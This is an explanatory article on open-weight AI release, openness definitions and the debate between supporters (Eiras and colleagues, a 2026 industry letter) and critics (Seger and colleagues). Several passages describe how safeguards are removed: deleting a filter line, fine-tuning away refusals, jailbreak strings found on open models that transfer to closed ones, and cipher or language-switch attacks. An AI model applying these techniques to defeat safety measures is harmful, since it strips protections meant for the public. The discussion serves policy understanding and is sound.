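# Open-Source AI Models and Wrappers: Shared Benefits and Dual-Use Risks

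## What open release of AI means

Open release is the practice of publishing parts of an artificial intelligence system so that people outside the organisation that built it can download them, run them and build on them. A language model, the kind of AI behind chat assistants and coding tools, is a mathematical function with billions or trillions of adjustable numbers, called weights. The file of weights is the part that draws the most attention. Developers set the weights through training, in which a computer repeatedly has the model predict the next fragment of text and adjusts the weights slightly to improve its predictions. Anyone who has the trained weights and a modest amount of code to run them has a working copy of the model.

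The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) puts the cost of developing a leading model at hundreds of millions of dollars. Once a model is released, downloading it costs almost nothing. This is why a small team gains so much from a release, and why some people worry about what a malicious team might do with the same model.

### The parts a developer can publish

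A developer can publish some parts of an AI system and withhold others. Basdevant, François and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*, separate the model, which consists of datasets, code and weights, from the system that people use. The system adds an interface, standing instructions and usage records on top of the model, and the chips and supporting software that the model runs on.

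Three of the parts are enough to use a model. The architecture specifies how many layers of calculation the model has and how they connect. The weights are the numbers used in those calculations. The inference code loads the weights and carries out the arithmetic.

The other parts show an outsider how the developer made and tested the model. Training code is the program, with its settings, that produced the weights. Training data is the text, images or other material the model learned from, and evaluation data is the set of questions the developer used to test it. With all of these and enough computing power, an outsider can try to rebuild the model or look for the source of an odd behaviour. Developers rarely release all of them. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) observe in *The Model Openness Framework* that developers withhold datasets more often than anything else.

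A wrapper, also called a harness or scaffold, is the software around a model that gives it instructions, tools, memory or a control loop. It contains no weights, only ordinary, readable code, so someone who has never trained a model can write and publish one. A wrapper can be open when the model is not, and vice versa. An open-source wrapper can send requests to a closed model, and a company can build a closed-source product on weights that anyone may download.

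### One request, from user to model and back

Suppose a reader asks the chat assistant on a public library's website whether any branch that opens on Sunday has a certain atlas. The wrapper receives the question first. It puts the library's standing instructions in front and adds the earlier messages of the conversation, because the model keeps no memory between calls. It also describes the tool the model can use, a catalogue search, and then sends everything to the model as one long text.

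The inference code cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns them into numbers. The model then computes a probability for every possible next token:

P(next token | all tokens so far; W)

where W stands for the weights. The code picks a token, adds it to the text and runs the calculation again, until the output is complete. In this case the first output is no answer at all. It is a short formatted request to search the catalogue. The model can only produce text, so the wrapper runs the search, pastes the results into the text and calls the model a second time. Now the output is a reply to the reader. The wrapper may pass it through a filter for unsuitable content, and it may save a record before it shows the reply on the screen.

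Who controls these steps depends on where the model runs. If a library rents a hosted model, the weights stay on the developer's computers and the library uses the model through an API, which lets one program send requests to another. A library that downloads the model runs everything itself.

| | Hosted by the developer | Downloaded by the user |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The user sees only the outputs | The user has a copy and can alter it |
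| Filters | The developer can screen requests and answers | The user decides whether to have any |
| Records of use | The developer can keep them | They stay with the user |
| Corrections | The developer changes the model for everyone | Each user decides whether to install them |
| Withdrawal | The developer can close an account | The developer cannot disable the copy |
| Computers | The developer supplies them | The user buys or rents them |

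When the French company Mistral released the weights of its Large 4 model, it warned that the safeguards on its API are not automatically included in the download and that teams running the model themselves must build their own, according to the Russian news report *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* (2026).

The last row describes a limit on the freedom that a download brings. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Beijing company Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters (for practical purposes, weights). At two bytes each they fill about 5.6 terabytes, and compressing them to half a byte each still leaves about 1.4 terabytes, far more than a home graphics card can hold, according to IT之家's *月之暗面 2.8 万亿参数 Kimi K3.1 Pro 开放权重，登顶 Agent Arena 开源模型榜*, a Chinese news report. The model activates only about 104 billion parameters at each step, which reduces the arithmetic but not the storage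 it needs. Many people who use such a model will therefore rent it from a hosting company, which then has most of the control that the table assigns to the developer.

Bengio and colleagues divide access more finely, into seven levels. At the first, outsiders cannot use the model at all. At the second, they can use it through a single application, at the third through an API, and at the fourth through an API that also lets them adjust the model with their own examples. From the fifth level on, they can download the weights. The sixth level adds data and code with restrictions on use, and the seventh removes those restrictions.

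### Open-weight and open-source

Companies and journalists often call any downloadable model "open source". The Open Source Initiative, which has maintained the definition of open-source software since 1998, uses the term more strictly. In October 2024 it published version 1.0 of its *Open Source AI Definition*, under which anyone must be free to use the system for any purpose without asking permission, and to study, modify and share it, with or without changes. So that people can exercise these freedoms, the developer must also supply the parameters, the complete code for training and running the system, and enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system.

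A model released with only its weights is open-weight, and it fails this test. Users can run and adapt it, but the Open Source Initiative argues that they cannot retrace its training or find where a bias arose, and so cannot fundamentally improve it.

The definition requires developers to describe their training data but not always to release it, which has drawn criticism. The security expert Bruce Schneier argues in *AI Industry is Trying to Subvert the Definition of “Open Source AI”* that training data is the source code of a neural network, so a definition that allows secret data makes no sense. The Open Source Initiative replies in its *Answers to Frequently Asked Questions* that people who modify a trained model do not necessarily work from its data, and that developers can often legally train on material, such as medical records, that they may not share. Developers must share the data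 they legally can, say where to find public or purchasable data, and describe the rest well enough that a hospital, for example, could assemble a dataset with the same structure from its own patients. This reply works better for modifying a model than for studying one. People can adapt a model to a new task without the original data, but without it, outsiders must rely on the developer's description to know whether the model learned from hazardous material.

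Few prominent models meet the definition. Volunteers who tested it found that Pythia, OLMo, Amber, CrystalCoder and T5 met it, all of them research models or fairly old ones. Meta's Llama 2, Microsoft's Phi-2, Mistral's Mixtral and xAI's Grok did not. The Open Source Initiative describes these results as a test of the definition, not as certification of the models. Two years later, Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) examined sixteen notable open releases and found that none came with the account of the data that the definition requires.

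The definition also sets no safety limits. It requires that people be free to use a model for any purpose, so a licence that forbids harmful uses disqualifies the model. BLOOM, from the BigScience research collaboration, did not meet the definition because of its licence terms, even though its makers had published its weights, data and code.

In the Model Openness Framework, White and colleagues list 17 components and check whether the developer has published each one (completeness) and whether it carries a licence without restrictions (openness). They then place the release in one of three classes.

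- Class III, "Open Model", requires the architecture, the final weights and documentation, including test results and a summary of the data.
- Class II, "Open Tooling", adds the code for training, running and testing the model, the evaluation data, and supporting tools, among which the framework counts wrapper code.
- Class I, "Open Science", adds the training datasets, the code that prepared them, a research paper and copies of the weights from intermediate stages of training.

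The two standards have different requirements. A Class III release can omit the training code and so fail the Open Source Initiative's test, while Class I requires the datasets themselves, which the Initiative does not always demand. The framework also relies on developers to classify their own models and on the public to dispute false claims. Paris, Moon and Guo (2025), in *Opening the Scope of Openness in AI*, consider a yes-or-no classification too crude for systems with so many parts and point to several graded alternatives, including the scale of Eiras and colleagues.

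### The leading open-weight models of late 2026

Kimi K3.1 Pro was the leading open-weight model on 3 December 2026, about three months behind the best closed models, according to the index that *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) uses to compare releases over time. Moonshot had put the model's weights on Hugging Face, the main public site for sharing models, on 4 November, and *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights* (TechNode, 2026) describes the model as the company's flagship. The leading French open-weight model is Mistral Large 4, which has a trillion parameters. Raschka ranks Amazon's Ergo first among American open-weight models. Its weights became public on 1 December, and it is Amazon's first open-weight model, according to *Amazon unveils open-weight AI model, Nvidia to expand model lineup* (UA.News), citing CNBC. Researchers have done much of their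 work on older model families: Meta's Llama, Alibaba's Qwen, DeepSeek's R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss.

Kimi is rightly called "open-weight" because of the terms of its licence. Users may run, modify and redistribute the model. But Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi K3.1 Pro* reports that a company that sells access to it and takes in more than 20 million dollars a year must first sign an agreement with Moonshot, and that the largest products must display the model's name. The required agreement alone conflicts with the freedom to use a system without asking permission.

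### Changing a model, and why release is hard to undo

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of data. A group that wants a model to write well in a minority language can download the weights, train on a collection of texts in that language and save the adjusted weights. This costs a small fraction of what the original training did, because the model has already learned most of what the task requires.

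Developers use the same technique, called refusal training, to make models decline certain requests. A homework service, for example, might train its model to explain how an essay works but decline to write one. The ability to write essays remains in the weights, and a little more training can make the model write them again. Mistral reports that Large 4 refuses, on average, 96.6 per cent of the harmful requests in three standard tests. This score describes the weights as released, before anyone has altered them.

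Many AI capabilities are dual-use, meaning they serve both beneficial and harmful ends, so it is often impossible to tell from a request whether it is harmful. A model that writes fluent Danish helps a newcomer write to a landlord, but it also removes the clumsy phrasing by which people used to recognise fraudulent letters.

The dispute over open release is about what happens to these capabilities and refusals once the weights are public. Anyone can copy or change the weights, and nobody can recall them. A copy works as well as the original and can run without contacting the developer. This lets a clinic keep its patients' notes on its own machines, but it also prevents the developer from seeing what a criminal does with another copy. Users can change the weights to add a language or remove the refusals. Bengio and colleagues expect that many users will have neither the skill nor the motive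 to remove refusals, and see the danger in the few who have both. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) also treats the safeguards on released weights as relatively easy to remove.

An open-weight model cannot be fully recalled once people have downloaded it. Hugging Face and similar sites can take a model down, which stops many casual users, but anyone who has saved the file can post it elsewhere. If someone discovers a dangerous flaw, the developer of a hosted model can correct it for every user at once, while an open-weight developer can only publish a new version and hope that people switch.

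Some users want this permanence. Once a copy is on their own disks, neither an export order nor a safety recall can disable it. *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров* reports that the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of models from OpenAI and Anthropic in June 2026, and that demand grew for European models beyond the reach of American export controls.

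## The case for open release

Supporters of open release know that nobody can recall published weights, but they argue that the benefits outweigh this drawback, and some hold this view even for far stronger models. *Near to Mid-term Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov et al., 2024) presents one of the more detailed versions of this argument. Its 24 authors, ten of them at the University of Oxford, feared that the tighter regulation large AI companies were calling for at the time would hurt open developers. A longer version from the same year, *Risks and Opportunities of Open-Source Generative AI* (Eiras, Petrov et al., 2024), extended the case to systems much more capable than any that existed.

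Eiras and colleagues start with ordinary software. More than 60 per cent of websites run on open-source servers such as Apache and Nginx, and a 2021 report for the European Union concluded that the economic benefits of open source greatly outweigh its costs. They think generative AI, which produces text, images and other material, could repeat this success if developers follow clear principles. They use "open source" for any published part of a system, so many of their examples are open-weight models.

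### Three stages of development

How much they recommend depends on how capable AI has become. They divide its development into stages defined by adoption and technical progress rather than dates.

- In the near term, people experiment with existing methods, and investment and use grow.
- In the mid term, those methods spread widely and developers scale them up. Capabilities rise along a predictable curve. More systems combine text with images, look up documents before they answer, or act as agents that carry out tasks for a user.
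- The long term begins with a technical advance that makes AI dramatically more capable, such as a new kind of architecture or a way to learn from much less data.

The shorter paper recommends open release for the near and mid term only. It offers no measurement that developers could use to determine when the long term has begun and the recommendation no longer applies.

### Grading models and licences

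Eiras and colleagues graded the openness of each component of existing models separately. They graded code from C1 to C5 and data, which they define to include the weights, from D1 to D5.

| Level | Code | Data, including weights |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Not published | Not published |
| 2 | Published under a highly restrictive licence | Available through a paid API |
| 3 | Published under a moderately restrictive licence | Published under a highly or moderately restrictive licence |
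| 4 | Published under a slightly restrictive licence | Published under a slightly restrictive licence |
| 5 | Published without restrictions | Published without restrictions |

The grade therefore depends on the licence, which they score separately. A licence earns one point for each of five permissions: to use the component in research, to use it for any commercial purpose, to modify it freely, to claim copyright in a modified version, and to publish that version under a different licence. A licence with 0 or 1 point is highly restrictive, one with 2 or 3 is moderately restrictive, one with 4 is slightly restrictive, and one with 5 has no restrictions.

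Kimi K3.1 Pro's licence earns the points for research and modification. The commercial point is harder to judge, because companies above a certain revenue need Moonshot's agreement before they sell access to the model. The criterion covers "any" commercial purpose, so on a literal reading Kimi loses the point. But in their longer paper, Eiras and colleagues gave the point to Meta's Llama 2 and 3, whose licences grant commercial use only up to 700 million monthly users, and by the same practice Kimi earns it too.

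The last two points depend on what people may do with their own versions. The table is based on the assumption that people may claim copyright in those versions but must pass on Moonshot's revenue condition.

| Permission | Apache 2.0 | BLOOM (RAIL licence) | Llama 3 | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Use in research | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Use for any commercial purpose | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1, or 0 if read literally |
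| Modify freely | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Claim copyright in a modified version | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 (assumed) |
| Publish that version under another licence | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 (assumed) |
| Total | 5 | 4 | 3 | 4, or 3 if read literally |

On these assumptions, Kimi's weights rank as D4, or as D3 on the literal reading, level with Llama. BLOOM's result shows how narrow the score is. The model failed the Open Source AI Definition because of its licence, yet that licence scores one point below the maximum here. It loses the point because people must keep the same terms on their modified versions. None of the five questions covers whether a licence forbids harmful uses.

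Eiras and colleagues applied the scale to 40 language models released between 2019 and 2023. They chose most of them for high user ratings on the comparison site Chatbot Arena, academic citations or downloads. The split between open and closed was roughly even for model weights and the code to run the models, and 23 of the 40 had weights that people could download under some licence. Training data and safety tests were much more closed. Ten models had undergone alignment, a late stage of training in which developers use people's preferences between answers to shape a model's behaviour. Only one of the ten had published alignment data, an early Anthropic language model whose weights were not released. Five models had automatic safety tests, but none of their developers had released the code for those tests.

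The parts that would help outsiders check a model's safety were the hardest to obtain, even when the weights were public. This is a problem for the case for openness as well as for the companies, because several of the claimed benefits depend on those parts.

In the longer paper, Eiras and colleagues extend the survey to 45 models and update it to May 2024. They add that the most open models, such as Pythia and T5, had the lowest ratings on Chatbot Arena. Both are small and T5 dates from 2019, so we can infer little from their ratings about how openness itself affects quality.

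### The benefits they claim

A business that uses a closed model through an API depends on a company that can change or withdraw it without warning. With its own copy of an open model, the business can adapt the model to its work, keep its data in-house and run the model on its own devices. Eiras and colleagues expect this control to matter most for agents, because a system that acts for its user has to fit into a larger set of programs. Open models also help people whom the large developers serve badly. Companies in low-income countries often find closed models too expensive and poor in the local language, and Hugging Face already hosts models that small groups have adapted to languages such as Basque.

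Researchers who have a model's weights can examine its internal calculations and read the probabilities it assigns to the next token, which an API often hides. Open models are credited with helping to produce direct preference optimisation, a way to train a model on people's preferences with less computation. Openness has also helped safety research. People have searched open training datasets such as the Pile for toxic material, and Meta published Llama Guard, a model that screens the requests and answers of other models. Open research also showed that fine-tuning is an efficient way to make a model safer and is equally efficient at removing its safeguards.

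Open release also benefits society at large. Sharing weights saves the energy of training similar models again. Publishing training data lets authors and courts see whether a model learned from copyrighted work. The paper also predicts that openness will increase trust, and cites a survey in which 61 per cent of people were ambivalent about AI or unwilling to trust it.

They qualify several of these claims. A free model still needs staff and computers, which large companies can afford more easily than small ones. Few citizens can make sense of a technical dataset, so publishing it may not win their trust. A group that builds on a company's model inherits the company's decisions about data and values, which is why the authors call even open models undemocratic at present. The evidence is mostly examples and reasoning, with few measurements. The benefits also depend on which parts a developer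 releases. Weights alone allow control and customisation, but settling a copyright dispute also requires some information about the training data.

### The costs they concede

Eiras and colleagues admit that people can fine-tune an open model to produce unsafe content. Their examples are GPT-4chan and the "uncensored" models on Hugging Face, whose makers designed them to follow any instruction. They also admit that a developer cannot roll back a release. Honest users may comply with a new licence if they hear of it, but malicious users will ignore it. To reduce these risks, Eiras and colleagues ask developers and hosting sites to adopt responsible release policies.

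In the longer paper, Eiras and colleagues suggest that the problem may shrink with time. Closed models often outpace open ones, so attackers should lose interest in old downloads and turn to better, monitored models. This argument is not very persuasive, because a criminal who wants to avoid monitoring has a good reason to keep the old model, and a model that can write a convincing scam now will still be able to in five years.

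### Their replies to four claims for closed models

Eiras and colleagues then answer four claims they hear from supporters of closed models. Their paper states most of these claims in absolute terms, with words such as "always" and "all", which makes them easier to rebut.

The authors conclude that closed models are not clearly safer than open ones, disputing the claim that closed models have inherently stronger safeguards. They acknowledge several studies that found fewer safety problems in closed models. But users have defeated those models' safeguards by fine-tuning a model through the developer's own service, writing in a cipher, and switching to another language, and it may be impossible to prevent every unwanted output. The examples prove that closed models' safeguards fail, but not that they fail as often or as completely as those of open models.

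Developers of closed models cannot always cut off access, although supporters of closed models say they can. Supporters of open release point out that thieves and careless customers can spread closed models too. An early customer leaked a Mistral model with 70 billion parameters. Some buyers, including governments, run closed models on their own premises, where the developer may be unable to shut them down. In the ordinary case, though, a company that discovers abuse of its API can still close the account.

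Another claim is that governments can make closed developers safer through regulation. The authors respond that regulators concentrate on large companies, that some companies have released closed models with poor safeguards or none, and that criminals ignore the rules and sell their own models. Meanwhile, honest users may pay more and have fewer models to choose from.

The last claim is that a model's provider must deal with every safety problem. Eiras and colleagues object that the danger usually depends on who is using the model and what else they have. Someone who wants to make a chemical weapon needs chemicals and equipment as well as instructions, and may find the instructions through a web search. Internet providers, cloud companies, social media sites and the police can also intervene. This is their best reply because it covers every step from a request to a harm. It is a weaker argument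 for removing the provider's safeguards, since people who rely on several layers of protection usually want to keep all of them.

The authors suspect that market leaders exaggerate the risks of open models to protect their business. Supporters of open release may have commercial interests too. Meta, then the best-known publisher of open-weight models, paid for travel and helped organise the collaboration behind the paper. The authors disclose this and state that Meta had no editorial input.

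### What they ask of developers and lawmakers

The shorter paper ends with five recommendations for developers who release a model.

- Publish the training and evaluation data, with a record of where the data came from, its copyright status and what the developer did to it.
- Test models before release, and build public tests for particular fields and for safety, which general tests cover badly.
- Carry out security audits at several levels for critical uses such as mental health. Automated attacks and expert testers should both try to break the model, and outside researchers should then test it in a controlled setting.
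- Compare the model with its closest closed competitor, so that people can see what they gain and lose by choosing the open one.
- Study the wider effects on society, including energy use and how well the data represents different groups.

In the longer paper, Eiras and colleagues add that before building a model, developers should consult the people it may affect and consider whether to build it and whether to release it openly. They also suggest licences that forbid certain uses if a model could be used illegally. A model released under such a licence would not meet the Open Source AI Definition.

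The recommendations are all voluntary. The authors oppose restrictions on publishing models. They also oppose any duty to publish, because companies need a return on their investment. They name no test result that should stop a release, so a developer who finds that a model gives real help to attackers could document this carefully, publish the weights and still be following every recommendation.

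Eiras and colleagues favour laws against misusing models and want developers to be free of liability for what others do, unless they built the model to encourage misuse. This protection would also exclude developers who obtain data, or produce models, that they know or reasonably suspect to be illegal. The reasoning is that the developer of an open model cannot foresee what thousands of strangers will do with it, and that legal uncertainty would drive away the volunteers and small groups that open development depends on.

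Such laws work best when the authorities can find the user, which is harder when the only records are on the user's own machine. The authors accept that technical measures cannot prevent or repair some harms, and they call for social mechanisms to support the people affected, but they do not say who would pay for these mechanisms.

### Opening far more capable systems

The longer paper has a separate argument about the long term. Eiras and colleagues assume that someone will build artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that performs well on a wide range of cognitive tasks. They call the discussion highly speculative and allow that AGI may never arrive. They then consider the cases with and without "technical alignment", meaning that AI systems behave as their creators and providers intend.

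The authors believe that if AGI arrives before anyone knows how to align it, nobody could control it or contain it, so it would make little difference whether its weights were public. The aim must be to avoid this situation, and they describe three ways in which open development could help. Many more scientists could work on alignment. Outsiders who study open models could notice dangerous behaviour early, and their warnings might delay the construction of an unaligned system. People could also use open systems to monitor closed ones.

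If alignment succeeds, a closed AGI does what its owner wants, whether or not that is good for anyone else. The authors recall that critics have accused tobacco, drug and oil companies of putting profit before public welfare. Courts, regulators and competitors can restrain such companies today, but the authors find it inconceivable that this balance would survive if one company or government alone controlled an AGI. If everyone has a copy, regulators can use theirs to supervise companies, and consumers can use theirs to defend their own interests. The authors hope that open AGI might in time even help countries settle conflicts and act together on problems such as climate change.

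They apply the same reasoning to lesser harms, arguing that closed ownership would worsen social manipulation, cultural bias and the concentration of wealth. They expect mass unemployment with either open or closed systems, and describe the idea that openness would create enough new jobs as more speculative.

The definition of alignment weakens this argument. If an aligned system serves whoever controls it, a terrorist group with the weights can align its copy as well as a regulator can. The balance of power holds only if the many people with good intentions can stop the few with bad ones, which is doubtful wherever attack is easier than defence. It also requires computing power as well as weights, since a public agency with a copy and a few chips could not match a company that can run a million copies at once. In the unaligned case, open development lets more people study alignment, but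 it also lets more people build stronger systems, which could bring the uncontrollable one closer.

The argument does establish that a closed AGI carries a danger of its own. Anyone who wants to keep such systems closed has to explain what would restrain their owners.

### If the models are no longer weak

The near-term case for open release rests partly on the limits of 2024 models. Eiras and colleagues wrote that catastrophic uses such as chemical warfare were not a substantial concern for existing models "given their limited capabilities". They thought safety in this period mostly meant preventing toxic content and dangerous advice, and stopping models from following malicious instructions.

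In the longer paper, Eiras and colleagues concluded that open models added little risk in computer security or biological weapons. On computer security, they argued that models perform badly on problems unlike those in their training data. They knew of no evidence that AI could find new ways to exploit "zero-days", software flaws unknown to the people who would have to fix them, though a single such exploit can sell for more than 100,000 dollars. An attacker who relied on known flaws would have to scan large parts of the internet for outdated systems, which existing defences would detect. On biological weapons, they argued that the hard part is obtaining and handling the materials, and that most of the useful information is already in textbooks and research papers.

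Leading models have become far better at security work since then, and supporters of open release no longer argue as though attackers had nothing to gain. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), an industry letter defending open models, assumes that attackers use advanced AI. Eiras and colleagues had already called for a fresh assessment if unpredictable changes overturned their assumptions.

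Most of the benefits of open release remain after such an assessment. A hospital or university gains more from a strong model that it can adapt and keep than from a weak one, so these benefits grow with capability, but so does the harm from being unable to recall a model.

Some of the four replies hold up better than others. Users still break the safeguards of closed models, but when a model can give serious help with an attack, a safeguard that stops most attempts is much more useful than one that anyone with the weights can train away. Thieves may still steal closed weights, but that is a reason to guard them better and hardly a reason to publish them. The reply about criminals who build their own models weakens the most, because a leading model costs so much to develop that a criminal group will have to use one somebody else has built. The reply about physical obstacles keeps much of its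 force for chemical and biological weapons, because a better model does not supply a laboratory. But the obstacles cited in that reply include practical know-how, and a capable model might teach some of it. Cyberattacks involve few physical obstacles.

It is also unclear whether the shorter paper's recommendation still applies. The paper predicted agents in the mid term, so widespread agents do not by themselves mean that the long term has begun. A dramatic jump in ability would mean that it has, but the paper never defines how large that jump must be. Supporters who can no longer assume that models are too weak to do great harm have two options. They can try to show, for each model, that its release adds little to what attackers already have. Or they can adopt the longer paper's argument, which accepts that AI is powerful and raises concerns about who owns it. That argument does not depend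 on models being harmless, but much less evidence supports it.

### The industry letter of July 2026

The letter Microsoft published on 24 July 2026 relies on the same worry about ownership, put in commercial terms. Its 25 signatories on the first day included Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta, but not OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, as Constantin (2026) pointed out in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*. OpenAI, Google and Amazon signed later, and by 3 August Microsoft counted more than 270 companies and organisations. Anthropic had not signed. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded three days after the letter with a warning about cyberattacks and biological attacks, but added that the company had never advocated a ban on open-weight models, according to Willison (2026) in *Open letters about AI development*.

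The letter came a week after Moonshot unveiled Kimi K3 and claimed that it rivalled the best models from OpenAI and Anthropic. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, reports that the news unsettled investors and led policymakers in Washington to raise the possibility of a crackdown on Chinese AI. Semafor's *Tech leaders back open-source AI* (2026) describes the letter as an effort to head off restrictions on open models. Before the large companies wrote, more than 200 start-ups had warned the government on 22 July that restricting access to models could weaken young American companies and leave the giants with a monopoly, according to The Indian Express' *Why Nvidia, Microsoft and Meta want the US to support open-weight AI*.

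Many of the signatories stand to make money from open models. Shepard notes that wider use of AI would increase sales of chips from companies like Nvidia. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out the computers on which customers run the models they download. Hugging Face, Together AI and Fireworks AI host open models or sell access to them, and companies such as Uber and Spotify could bargain for lower prices if they had an alternative to closed models. OpenAI and Google support the letter even though both sell closed models, but their support commits them to little because the letter includes no request for any company to publish anything. Anthropic, for its part, makes its money from closed models. Commercial interest is therefore a poor guide to which side is right, though it does explain why the letter focuses on markets and contains little about how to test a model for danger.

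The signatories' economic argument is more developed than the one in the academic papers. They want organisations to match models to tasks, using small, cheap ones for everyday work and the most expensive for problems that need them. They argue that open weights create competition among chipmakers, cloud companies and application developers, as well as model makers. Customers who can take a model elsewhere are also less likely to become dependent on one supplier, and they can keep the improvements they make.

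On safety, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", including that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. They respond that defenders need models as good as the attackers' to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. They also argue that if a country relies on a handful of closed models, a breach or failure in one could affect everybody who uses it. This second argument was absent from the replies of 2024, which covered whether closed models leak but not what happens when a whole economy relies on a few of them. Neither argument requires every model to be open, since developers could give defenders access to a closed model, and several competing closed models would also spread the risk.

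The signatories rely heavily on the history of open-source software, where public scrutiny has often improved security. The comparison has limits, because they defend open weights and do not ask developers to publish their training data or code. A programmer can read source code, find the faulty line and send in a correction that everyone can install, but nobody can read billions of weights this way. Researchers can probe a model for faults and train a better version, but an attacker may prefer to keep the faulty one.

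Willison was surprised that the letter defended distillation, the practice of training one model on the outputs of another. American companies had accused Chinese developers of using it to copy their models. The signatories regard it as a normal technique for improving and testing models, and want narrow legal remedies against unlawful copying rather than a broad restriction. Distillation lets a small developer bring an open model closer to a closed one without paying for all of the original research. Even if a company keeps its weights secret, some of its model's abilities can still end up in a model that anyone can download.

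At the end of the letter, the signatories ask the government to give start-ups and researchers more access to computing power and to invest in shared datasets, tools and tests. They also ask it to avoid "premature restrictions" on open models, but do not say what evidence would make a restriction timely.

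## The case against releasing the most capable models

Most people who argue against open release want developers to withhold only the weights of models that could do grave harm, at least until society can cope with them, and to keep publishing the rest. Seger, Dreksler and colleagues make this argument in detail in *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (2023). They write that openness has so far brought large net benefits in most of software and AI, and they do not claim that any model of 2023 was too dangerous to publish. In *AI Researchers and Executives Continue to Underestimate the Near-Future Risks*, a February 2026 post, a blogger calls open-source software one of humanity's most valuable public goods and does not support regulating open models yet, but warns that nobody has a plan for the dangerous ones.

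The two sides therefore agree about weak models but disagree about what a developer should do with a model that might be dangerous, and about who has to prove what before its release.

### Which models the argument covers

Seger and colleagues focus on "highly capable" models, which perform well across a broad range of mental tasks, often as well as a person or better. They avoid the more common term "frontier model" because the frontier keeps advancing, and a model that can help someone make a weapon remains dangerous after a better one appears. They would therefore apply the same caution to models some way behind the most advanced ones.

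The harms that could justify withholding a model are extreme, such as serious physical injury on a large scale or the breakdown of services that a society depends on. One cited measure sets the threshold at tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The main examples are biological and chemical weapons and cyberattacks on infrastructure. "Open-source" here means that anyone can download the model's architecture and weights, whatever the licence.

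They offer no test for which models a developer may publish and which it should hold back, leaving that to later work by developers, standards bodies and the open-source community. They quote an estimate from Anthropic that models might start to give real help with the misuse of biology within two to three years. That period ended in 2026, so anyone who applies the argument today has to judge whether each model already poses that danger.

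### What a release gives an attacker

Filters are the easiest safeguard to remove because they are ordinary code that runs alongside the model. Someone with the weights can write new inference code that leaves the filter out. Users of the image generator Stable Diffusion could disable its filter by deleting a single line of code.

Fine-tuning takes more work. Seger and colleagues estimate that an attacker needs computing power, a suitable set of examples, and about as much knowledge as a graduate course in machine learning provides. The attacker can then remove the model's refusals or strengthen its dangerous abilities. Some companies also let customers fine-tune hosted models, but the company can inspect the examples first.

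A release can also make closed models easier to attack. Researchers used the weights of two open models, Vicuna-7B and Llama 2, to search automatically for strings of characters that make a model obey harmful requests. The strings also worked on GPT-4, Bard and Claude, whose weights the researchers did not have. So a developer who publishes a model may create a problem for companies that had no say in the decision.

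Misusing a released model costs far less than training one. Seger and colleagues put the cost of training the largest Llama 2 model at 1.7 to 3.4 million dollars, and the cost of running it on a 750-word prompt at 0.2 to 6 cents. An attacker who needs to find only one flaw in one important system may not need many prompts. An attacker using a model as large as Kimi K3.1 Pro will probably have to rent computers, which gives investigators a lead they would not get if the attacker ran a small model on a laptop.

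### Why it matters that nobody can undo a release

Both camps accept that a developer cannot recall published weights. Seger and colleagues add that many users will not want the corrected version. Ordinary software updates usually protect the person who installs them, but a safety update to a model often removes something the model could do. Someone who makes nude art with an image generator therefore has a reason to keep the old version, and perhaps to say nothing about its flaws. An attacker has a stronger reason, so the copies that most need the update are the least likely to get it. Honest developers can also spread flaws by building products on a model before anyone has noticed what is wrong with it.

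When the evidence is unclear, a developer has reason to wait, because it cannot undo the release of a dangerous model. If the model proves harmless, the developer can publish it a few months later, and the public has lost only those months of use. Seger and colleagues conclude that a model needs more thorough tests before an open release than before a hosted one. Testers should also fine-tune the model, as an attacker would, because tests of the original reveal little about what an altered copy will do.

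Taken too far, the same reasoning would justify withholding every model forever, because no test can rule out all harm. Withholding a model also achieves less if someone else can soon build an equivalent. Training GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and by September 2022 a developer could in theory have matched it for $450,000. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* cites an estimate by the research institute Epoch AI that open models in 2026 are only about four months behind closed ones on average. Withholding a model therefore mostly delays access to its capabilities. Seger and colleagues seem to accept this, saying that some models should not be open "at least initially" and might become safe to publish as defences improve. A delay of a few months is much more useful if people spend it repairing vulnerable systems.

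### What the developer can no longer see

In September 2025, Anthropic detected a Chinese state-sponsored hacking group using its programming tool, Claude Code, to try to break into roughly 30 targets around the world. The company describes the case in the prospectus for its stock market listing, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*. Anthropic was too late to stop a few of the break-ins, but it could detect the group because the group's requests went through its service. If the group had run an open-weight model on its own machines, the model's developer would have had no requests to examine, no account to suspend, and no way to correct the group's copy.

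The blogger makes a similar point about *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay of nearly 20,000 words that Amodei published in early 2026. Amodei's proposed defences against misuse include training models to follow a set of principles, using separate programs to detect and block answers about biological weapons, and keeping powerful AI away from dangerous people. According to the blogger, all of these defences fail once an attacker has the weights, yet the essay never mentions open models.

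Society also learns less about misuse when models are released openly. A company that sees failed attempts can study them and improve its filters. When attackers use their own copies, usually only the victims can notice, and they may never find out which model was involved. A lack of known attacks with open models is therefore weak evidence that few occur.

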